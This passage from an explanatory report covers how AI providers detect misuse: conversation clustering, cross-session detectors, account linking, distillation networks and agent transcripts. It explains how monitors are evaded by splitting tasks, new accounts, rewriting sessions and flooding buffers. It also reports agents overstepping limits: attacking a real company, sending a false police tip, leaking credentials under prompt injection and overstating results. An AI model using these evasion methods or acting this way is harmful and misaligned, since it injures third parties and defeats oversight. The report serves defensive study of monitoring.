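The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's policy forbids translating such material as well as writing it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. People in the unflagged conversations did not necessarily get what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

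A weakness of this comparison is that it treats one model's scores as the truth. Those scores agreed fairly well with human judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on the 200 conversations that staff had read. But if the model and the classifiers both missed the same type of harm, a cluster of conversations involving that harm would look harmless on both measures, and nobody would have a reason to open it.

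### Why one rare case disappears

The most alarming request in the invented batch, the threatening letter, ended up in a cluster called "Fix errors in computer code". Raising k to 3 could give the letter its own cluster, but separating every unusual conversation in a sample of a million would produce far more clusters than staff could read.

The labelling step makes a lone case even harder to see. If the letter were in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, its description would have only a 5% chance of being among the 50 that the model reads before naming the cluster. Even if the model read it, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster.

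Sampling also makes isolated misuse harder to find. If a provider runs Clio on a random 1% of its traffic, a spam operation with 50,000 conversations would contribute about 500 to the sample, but a single dangerous conversation has a 99% chance of being left out. A classifier that reads every conversation is much better suited to finding isolated conversations like this.

Coordinated groups can escape too if they are small enough. Anthropic does not publish the values of k it uses, because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Mixing topics might also help a group hide. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics. If a spammer asked for essay help before asking for keywords, Clio might group the conversation with the students' conversations.

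### Why clusters do not trigger bans

A cluster shows that several people asked for similar things, but it cannot establish that they know each other or that any of them meant harm. The bakery owner in the example asked for the same kind of help as the roofing accounts and did nothing wrong.

Suppose a provider banned all 1,000 accounts in a suspicious cluster that contained one conversation from each. If the 3% error rate applied, about 30 of the banned users would have had conversations that did not clearly fit the cluster's description. The provider would also ban any users whose conversations fit the description but had an innocent purpose.

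Cluster names can make ordinary conversations look harmful. Clio's instructions direct the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically and to slightly prefer names that do so. Anthropic acknowledges that this favours recall over precision, and that a name often reflects the most concerning conversations in a cluster more than the typical ones. Ordinary legal guidance might end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". If staff ask the model to identify a problem in every conversation and don't allow "none" as an answer, it will report one every time.

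Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so a cluster that seems to have grown by half since last month may only have different boundaries. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories and using clusters as a source of examples. It wrote this advice for outside researchers in a 2026 pilot, but the same cautions probably apply to safety work.

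For these reasons, Anthropic treats a suspicious cluster as a lead. Designated safety staff read the flagged conversations and investigate the accounts before the company removes any of them.

### Related systems at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google has developed *Urania*, a tool similar to Clio with stronger privacy guarantees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that Clio's privacy depends on a language model following instructions such as "do not include any proper nouns", which may not work with future models. Urania instead uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the probability of a published result.

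Like Clio, Urania turns conversations into vectors and groups them with k-means, but it adds random noise when it calculates the cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

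Liu and colleagues suggest that such information could help providers detect violations of their safety policies, but Google's published use of Urania on real traffic has had a different purpose. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot. After discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, they had roughly 800, on subjects such as marketing and teaching. Their privacy setting was strict enough that adding or removing one conversation could change the probability of any given statistical result by only about 4%.

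Such a system could still reveal a large spam campaign, because the guarantee covers one conversation at a time and a campaign may involve thousands. It would hide a single dangerous conversation by design. Its output also could not identify the accounts behind a campaign, so the provider would need a second, less private search to act on the campaign.

Microsoft's monitoring of OpenAI models on Azure seems to rely more on counting. To find recurring patterns, Microsoft considers factors such as how often a customer's prompts and the models' replies contain harmful content and how severe it is. Authorised employees may review what the system flags. This approach should work well against a customer who repeatedly asks for forbidden material, but it looks less suited to the keyword network, in which no single request was harmful.

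OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI has previewed for customers with zero data retention, looks for that context across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the text behind it. The customer would then have to judge whether the requests were abusive.

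## Linking sessions and accounts to find a divided task

Clustering can find many people asking for the same thing, but it is much less useful for catching one person who asks for several different things and combines the answers. The sessions used to build a phishing kit would probably fall into separate clusters, one about moving websites and another about office email, each full of legitimate requests.

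The model normally has no memory of earlier sessions, so someone who splits a task across sessions can give an ordinary reason for wanting each part and carry only the useful output into the next session.

### How much dividing a task helps

Isak and Dressman measured the effect on nine models, three each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, and broke each into a fixed list of subtasks. Each model had tools for searching the web, reading pages, saving files, sending email and starting a server. It received the subtasks in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions that shared only the outputs a later step needed. They ran each combination of model, goal and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

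Another model then scored the combined outputs against a checklist of what the finished product would need. A run counted as a success if it earned at least 50% of the points.

| How the model received the subtasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 18.7% |
| Several turns of one conversation | 26% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the subtasks were in separate sessions. More of those runs failed because an early step had gone wrong and later sessions lacked something they needed.

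The averages hide large differences between models. Dividing the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the weapon task and never produced a phishing page or email, no matter how the subtasks were sent.

The success rates measure partial progress, and the phishing checklist was somewhat generous. It gave one point for a page without a "demo" label and another for an email without one. GPT-5.6 Sol received each point in 21.7% of its runs without producing either item. In principle, a run that produced only a convincing email could therefore have counted as half a kit. This flaw applied to all three delivery methods, so it probably affects the absolute rates more than the rise from one method to the next.

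### Reading the whole history

The obvious way to find a divided task is to show a monitor all of a user's sessions at once. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It contains 26 attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions, on workplace AI agents such as customer-support and code-review assistants. It also has 28 harmless histories, half of which include work that resembles an attack.

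Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged these histories by reading each session separately, the complete log, or a buffer of the 50 messages that a ranking program scored as most surprising.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to spot by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite all 113 attack sessions that Sonnet had flagged when given each session on its own. Opus had up to six attempts per session to produce a version that Sonnet would not flag, and it had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. It succeeded with 90 of the 113 sessions.

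| What the monitor read | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on 14 difficult harmless histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| The 50-message buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

Sonnet missed half the rewritten attacks, even though the complete log contained all the evidence and the longest log filled only 14.8% of the text it could read at once. In six cases it flagged a session when reading it alone but found nothing wrong with the complete log, probably because dozens of ordinary-looking sessions made the suspicious one seem insignificant. Reading all the sessions together also creates a new weakness, because a user can scatter fragments across many sessions that form an instruction to the monitor when joined.

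The buffer did best after the rewriting, but with only 26 attacks the margins of error overlap, and Azarafrooz calls the numbers directional. The rewriting also targeted only the session-by-session monitor. Someone who knew about the buffer could try to make the important messages unsurprising, but the experiment did not test this.

### Keeping a record of the parts

Isak and Dressman propose a detector, also called Magnet, that records which parts of an attack each user has already obtained. Experts first list the attacks that concern them and the components each requires. A language model then reads the assistant's side of every session and marks the components it supplied. It ignores the user's prompts because anyone can invent an innocent reason for a request, but a working password-capturing form functions the same way regardless of that reason.

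The marks for one session form a vector of ones and zeros. A bitwise OR combines the vectors, which means that a component counts as soon as any session has supplied it:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

Magnet flags the user when V contains a large enough fraction of the components of any listed attack. In this invented example, the threshold is 75% and phishing has four components: a password form, an email template, hosting instructions and code for sending bulk email.

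| Day | What the session produced | Session vector | User's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A copy of a login page | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Tuesday | A history essay | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Wednesday | A password-reset email | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Thursday | A shorter version of the email | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Friday | Instructions for setting up a web server | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |

No session supplies more than one component, but by Friday the user has three of the four, so Magnet raises a flag. A reviewer can see what triggered it. The essay and the repeated email do not affect the result.

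An office administrator who moved the company's website that week could have exactly the same record. The problem grows with time, because the record can only gain components. Suppose each harmless session has a 1% chance of supplying each of the four components, and that these chances are independent. The probability that an innocent user has at least three of them is then:

| Harmless sessions | Chance of a false flag |
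|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 200 | 91% |

The 1% is an assumption, and components that few people need would accumulate far more slowly. A provider could also let old marks expire, but a patient attacker could wait for that.

Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and report that all the detectors they tested remained fairly stable. They claim in their introduction that such sessions weaken a detector that compresses the history, but their results do not support this. The experiment tested whether a real attack stays visible among harmless sessions, not how often a long, entirely harmless history sets off an alarm.

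### How the detectors compare

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attack attempts. One of the other detectors checked each session separately. The second used a compressed history, as Azarafrooz's buffer does, but kept only the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. All three detectors used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

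| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision P follows from its F1 score and its recall R. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R):

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.84 × 0.75) / (1.50 − 0.84) ≈ 0.95

All the scores are consistent with a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. With that split, the session-by-session detector caught 75 attacks and raised three false alarms, the compressed history caught 121 and raised seven, and Magnet caught 126 and raised six. Looking across sessions therefore clearly helps, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history and raised one fewer false alarm.

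Precision would be far lower in real traffic, where harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. Magnet wrongly flagged six of 168 harmless scenarios, or about 3.6%. If 100 of a provider's million users were assembling an attack, Magnet would catch 75 and wrongly flag about 35,700 others, for a precision of 0.2%. Ordinary users might set off fewer alarms, since failed attacks look more suspicious than normal chat, but users with long histories might set off more. Six errors are also too few to estimate the rate with much confidence.

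Isak and Dressman also tried to defeat the compressed history by flooding it. In 100 attacks, they repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times to push other evidence out of the 20-message buffer.

| Copies | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

They conclude that duplication defeats the compressed history and leaves Magnet fairly stable. Only the last two rows support this. The compressed history did better with five copies than with one, and at 15 copies it beat Magnet by nine points. With 100 attacks, a recall near 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so most of the movement in the first four rows could be due to chance. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%, even though copying a session cannot add or remove a component.

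The sharp fall comes at 20 copies, when a single repeated message could fill the entire buffer. A provider could probably prevent much of this by deleting near-identical messages before ranking them.

### What the lists leave out

Magnet can recognise only categories of attack that an expert has already broken into parts. Both attacks in the experiment belonged to such categories, so the results are little evidence of whether Magnet would detect a type of fraud that nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman compare the method with signature-based detection in computer security, which is precise and easy to interpret but does not generalise to unfamiliar attacks.

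They also assume an opponent who does not adapt. A person who knew about the lists could get one component from a search engine and stay below the threshold. That person could also send each subtask to whichever company's model was most willing to help, so no provider would hold the full record.

The simplest way to evade detection is to open another account. If the user in the example had used a second account to request the emails, the first account's record would be 1 0 1 0 and the second's 0 1 0 0, so neither would reach 75%. Magnet could combine them into 1 1 1 0 only if the provider knew both accounts belonged to the same person.

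### Linking accounts

To connect such accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest using correlators that are harder to multiply than user IDs. Each has its own weaknesses.

| Correlator | How a user can break the link | Whom it can wrongly join |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Using a different or stolen card | Relatives, or colleagues with a company card |
| Device fingerprint | Changing machines or browser settings | People who share a computer |
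| IP address | Using a VPN or proxy | Everyone on a campus or office network |
| API key | Using several keys, or a stolen one | All the customers of one app |

A wrong link is especially harmful with a method like Magnet because it merges the records of unrelated people. If a provider treated a university's IP address as one user, a thousand students could together complete several lists of components in a day. A match is stronger evidence when strangers rarely share the identifier, so a shared card is much stronger evidence than a shared campus network. Several matches are stronger still, unless one innocent cause explains them all, such as a family sharing an address, a computer and a card.

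Stolen credentials create the opposite problem, because they put an attacker's activity into an innocent customer's record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the same investigation, Anthropic also linked people without relying on a shared account. It judged from their methods and aims that several groups of suspected members of the ShinyHunters collective belonged to one operation, although the groups had their own tools and ways of working. An attacker cannot break this kind of link by changing payment cards, but it depends on an analyst's judgement, and two criminals may have learned the same technique separately.

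### Matching the way an agent writes

The text of conversations can also link sessions or accounts. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a matcher to decide whether two transcripts came from the same AI agent, meaning the same underlying model with the same hidden instructions. They generated 240,000 conversations using six models, 40 sets of instructions and 70 topics. They then tested the matcher on instructions that were not in its training data. In the main test, non-matching agents used the same underlying model and discussed the same topic, so the matcher had to rely on the effect of the instructions alone.

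The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The matcher scored 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50. When another model paraphrased every reply, the score fell by about 0.10, but ten pairs of conversations were enough to bring it back to 0.94.

White and colleagues also tried the matcher on real conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. It scored 0.96 on the raw text, mainly because scammers reuse messages. After the researchers removed the repeated messages, it scored 0.81, although their paper's introduction gives 0.87.

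These scores are high enough to help check a suspected link but too low for a search through all accounts. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million possible pairs. With one conversation per account, the matcher at one setting found 37% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 9.5% of the others. At that rate, it would produce about 4.7 million false links across all 50 million pairs. With 50 conversations per account, a setting that found 76% of matching pairs would still produce more than 3.6 million false links.

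The method also identifies AI agents, but the study does not show that it can identify human users. It might help a provider when a criminal's AI agent writes the prompts for many accounts. It seems more useful to outsiders, such as a bank comparing scam messages, because a provider can already read the instructions customers give its model.

### The networks that copied Claude

The largest published examples of linked accounts involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of over 16 million.

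That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. Individual prompts could also look ordinary, such as Anthropic's example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The evidence was that variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

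Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to link accounts and requests. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the traffic it attributed to MiniMax fitted the company's product plans, and nearly half of that traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

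Resellers made the links harder to interpret. Many accounts belonged to commercial services that sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Linking those accounts would identify the reseller, but investigators would need more evidence to tell which customer was copying the model.

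A single account's activity may reveal little, as later figures from Anthropic show. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of between five and six requests per account per day. Anthropic also said that Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' questions and presenting Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. If so, the prompts looked ordinary because they came from ordinary users.

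The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was easier to spot. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That peak averages roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, so a simple volume limit might have caught many of the accounts.

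Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions because the logs are private, and the accuser is a competitor of the accused. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) support the general claim in a joint advisory, and add that the companies spread requests over several providers and use intermediaries that automatically obscure user metadata. Both tactics deprive any one provider of the signals it would need to link the requests. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers partly for this reason.

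Detection is only part of the defence, since a reseller can replace a banned account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer methods have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, which make each account less useful to a copier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false positive rate of the company's classifiers below 0.1 percent, but warns that legitimate customers may have to pay for wrongly blocked requests.

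### The privacy cost of long histories

A provider cannot know in advance who is dividing a task, so it has to keep and compare the histories of people doing nothing wrong. Retention periods limit how far back it can look. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report, describes a move towards 30-day retention for Anthropic's most capable models, including for customers who would prefer no storage. Anthropic's reasons include attacks on customers through their compromised accounts or keys. It caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time.

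Magnet could let a provider store less text, because it needs only the ones and zeros once it has processed a session. But a reviewer who had only the record 1 1 1 0 could not tell the phisher from the office administrator, and the administrator would have no conversation to point to in their defence. If the provider keeps the text so that staff can check alerts, every false alarm may expose weeks of someone's conversations. In the example with a million users, staff would have reason to open the histories of about 35,700 innocent people.

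Linking accounts also reduces privacy by connecting activities that a person keeps separate. Someone may use one account for work and another to ask about an illness or a divorce, and a shared device or payment card can link the two. Linking can also reveal who a user is. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the same method could identify a user with a good reason to stay anonymous. White and colleagues warn that distinctive instructions in a personalised AI agent could also reveal its owner. They would restrict their matcher to public commercial services and large malicious operations.

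The same records could be used for more than catching attackers. Isak and Dressman suggest adapting Magnet to detect users whose delusions or risk of self-harm build up over weeks. This might let someone help earlier, but the provider would have to keep a running record of its users' mental health.

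## How agent transcripts differ from chat logs

Suppose the owner of a small news website asks a chatbot how to check that the site's ads open the right pages, and the chatbot replies with a short checklist. The usage log holds one question and one answer, and a reader can easily tell who wrote each.

The owner could instead ask an AI agent with a browser to do the checking. The agent transcript might look like this invented one.

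| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Standing instructions: use the browser, never log in or buy anything |
| 2 | User | A request to check that the site's advertisements open the right pages |
| 3 | Model | Reasoning: open the home page, then click each advertisement |
| 4 | Model | Tool call: open the home page |
| 5 | News website | Page text and a screenshot, including readers' comments |
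| 6 | Model | Tool call: click the first advertisement |
| 7 | Advertiser's website | Page text and a screenshot |
| 8–61 | Model and websites | 27 more clicks and the 27 pages they opened |
| 62 | Model | Report: two of the 28 advertisements open the wrong page |

The owner wrote one of the transcript's 62 entries. The model wrote 31, and websites supplied 29, including comments from readers who didn't know an AI system would process what they wrote.

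Agent transcripts can be far longer than chat logs. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic monitors agents that operate a desktop. A single interaction with these agents can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, alternating between reasoning and tool calls without human turns.

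### Evidence of what the agent did

When someone asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the provider usually cannot tell whether the person sent it. If an agent sends the email, the transcript contains the tool call and the mail server's response. A monitor can therefore distinguish between refused requests, failed attempts and completed attempts. It can also use the timing of each step and the amount of data the agent handled.

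But a record of actions can still look harmless when the harm comes from repeating them. Website owners earn money when visitors click on advertisements. At an assumed 20 cents per click, the 28 clicks in the example would earn the owner $5.60. If the owner ran the same check every five minutes for 30 days, each of the 8,640 transcripts would look just like the honest one. Together they would contain about 242,000 clicks worth about $48,000, and the advertisers would be paying for visitors who did not exist.

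Sumers and colleagues give a similar example. A user who asks Claude to click a button could be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A monitor has to count clicks across sessions to tell the two apart.

The order of steps can also matter. IT staff reset passwords, open mailboxes and copy files every day. An agent that does all three on one executive's account, at a company where the user does not work, is probably helping with a break-in. A user can hide such a sequence by splitting it across sessions, as with the phishing kit.

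### Unclear intent and no natural unit to label

An agent transcript often contains less evidence of intent than a chat. In a chat, people explain what they want, react to the answer and ask for changes, and each message gives a monitor more evidence. The website owner wrote a single sentence and then left the agent to work. The model's reasoning provides some of the missing evidence, but it records the model's interpretation of the request, which may be wrong.

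Agent transcripts are also harder to label as training examples for a monitor. If someone asks an agent to attack a server, gets a refusal and then has the agent fix a web page, a single "harmful" label for the whole transcript would also cover the refusal and the repair. A monitor trained on that label could learn to flag both. Labelling every tool call separately is too fine-grained, because the same command to read a file appears in both honest and criminal work.

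*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses a unit between the two. A language model divides each transcript into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm raised during the reasoning counts as an early detection. Another step labels each chunk in the context of everything before it, and leaves the chunk unlabelled if the policy questions have no clear answer.

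This keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but it also means the monitor learns least from the most ambiguous dual-use steps, and its test scores probably come from the clearer cases. Chunks would not help detect the click fraud either, because no single chunk in those transcripts is harmful.

### Who caused the action

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks from agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. If an agent sends a company's customer list to an outside address, any of the three could be the cause. Outside attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result and the agent follows them.

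| Cause | What an investigator would look for | What could mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| User | A request for the action in the user's messages | Someone tricked the user into pasting the request, or stole the account |
| Outside text | An instruction in a page, file or tool result that the agent read first | The log omits that text, or the agent read it in an earlier session |
| Model | No instruction that asks for the action | The developer's instructions were vague, or the model gave a false reason |

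Even a request in the user's own message may not reflect what the user intended. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine-looking steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. In a real attack, the transcript would show an employee asking an agent to steal the employee's own credentials.

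A user's approval of an agent's action is also weak evidence that the user intended it. Some agents ask before taking a risky step, and the transcript may record the answer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Many would presumably have approved a harmful step without reading the request.

Injected instructions can be hard to trace. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In one case that outsiders reported to the company, a malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were an approved destination.

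Anthropic's warning applies to a log that keeps only the tool calls, but it seems too strong for one that also keeps the full tool results, because an investigator could find the planted instruction in those results. Keeping them creates a privacy risk, however, since they often contain other people's data. Even a full log of one session may not be enough. An agent with a memory can store a planted instruction and follow it days later in another session. In a team of agents, one agent may summarise a page containing a planted instruction for another, whose transcript would then show the instruction as part of a message from a trusted agent.

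The model's own explanation may not be enough to tell whether a transcript shows misuse. The tests in Anthropic's September assessment were hacking exercises with fictional targets, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a customer's usage log, the same transcript would look much like a criminal's, because it would show a person requesting an attack and the model then attacking a real company.

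In July, Anthropic initially reported that the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated, because their reasoning repeatedly included that claim. It later withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs. The reasoning can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcript of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the model's claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

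Anthropic got better evidence by editing what the models had seen and rerunning them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the edits added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour until it had unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. An investigator could test a suspected prompt injection the same way, by removing the suspicious web page and checking whether the agent still leaks the file. This would take time and access to the same model, so it suits a few serious cases better than routine alerts.

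### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an investigator depends on the full transcript. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude filled in and submitted the form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

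The police had only the text of the form, which could have come from a confused witness, a prankster or someone using an AI system to waste police time. Anthropic also had the instructions given to Claude. Nobody had asked for a false tip, and no published account mentions hidden instructions on the page, so the model is the most likely source of the tip. But the instructions were also at fault, because they did not rule out sending forms. They forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything "destructive", and Claude may not have treated a polite message to the police as destructive.

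If the same tip had come from a customer's agent, the provider would have needed the user's prompt to decide what to do. If the user had asked for a false witness statement, they should probably lose their account. If they had asked the agent to test web forms, they may have been careless, but a ban would punish them mainly for the model's mistake.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The evidence had been in the log since July, but a search for hacking or malware would have been unlikely to flag three polite sentences in a web form.

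Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The clearest early case of large-scale agent misuse came to light in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the break-ins succeeded and attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group.

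The attackers chose the targets and built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not say which monitor flagged the attack or how long the attackers had been active by then. Over the next ten days, its staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. They used Claude to help analyse the records.

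The logs suggested that the operation was automated. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to type. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Plenty of honest software also sends rapid requests and processes large files, so the evidence of crime came from the agent's actions, such as testing stolen passwords on other organisations' systems.

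The logs also contained some hints about the people involved. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. This is weak evidence of who they were, since many people keep similar hours and a careful group could fake such a schedule. Klein said Anthropic also relied on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and evidence he could not disclose.

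#### How much the agent did by itself

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its shorter summary of the case says that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Human work would then make up about 1% to 14% of the time spent on that stage.

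Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90%, and counting requests could give a very different figure from counting hours or decisions. The estimate also seems to leave out building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and the one that took the most human work. He thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but said it was not fully automatic.

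Anthropic also corrected its evidence on speed. A day after publication, the company changed the summary's figure from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but a simple script could reach it.

Claude's own reports were unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and an investigator who counted victims from its reports would probably have counted too many. The tool results are better evidence because they show whether a login worked.

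#### What critics said of the evidence

Many security researchers objected that outsiders could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He added that the attackers' techniques were standard and existing tools could detect them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the announcement a "marketing stunt".

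Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. Klein responded to the criticism about indicators by saying Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others. SC Media noted that the lack of corroboration did not invalidate Anthropic's claims.

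Publishing the indicators could have confirmed that the break-ins happened and helped other victims detect their own, but it would have revealed little about how much Claude did without human help, because that evidence is in Anthropic's usage logs. Anthropic could have answered much of Easterly's question by publishing the number and timing of human messages in each campaign, without naming any victims.

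Without such figures, the 80 to 90% remains an estimate by the company that sells the model. The case for monitoring whole sequences of agent activity does not depend on the exact percentage, because the individual tasks would still have looked ordinary even if people had done half the work.

### Activity that never reaches the log

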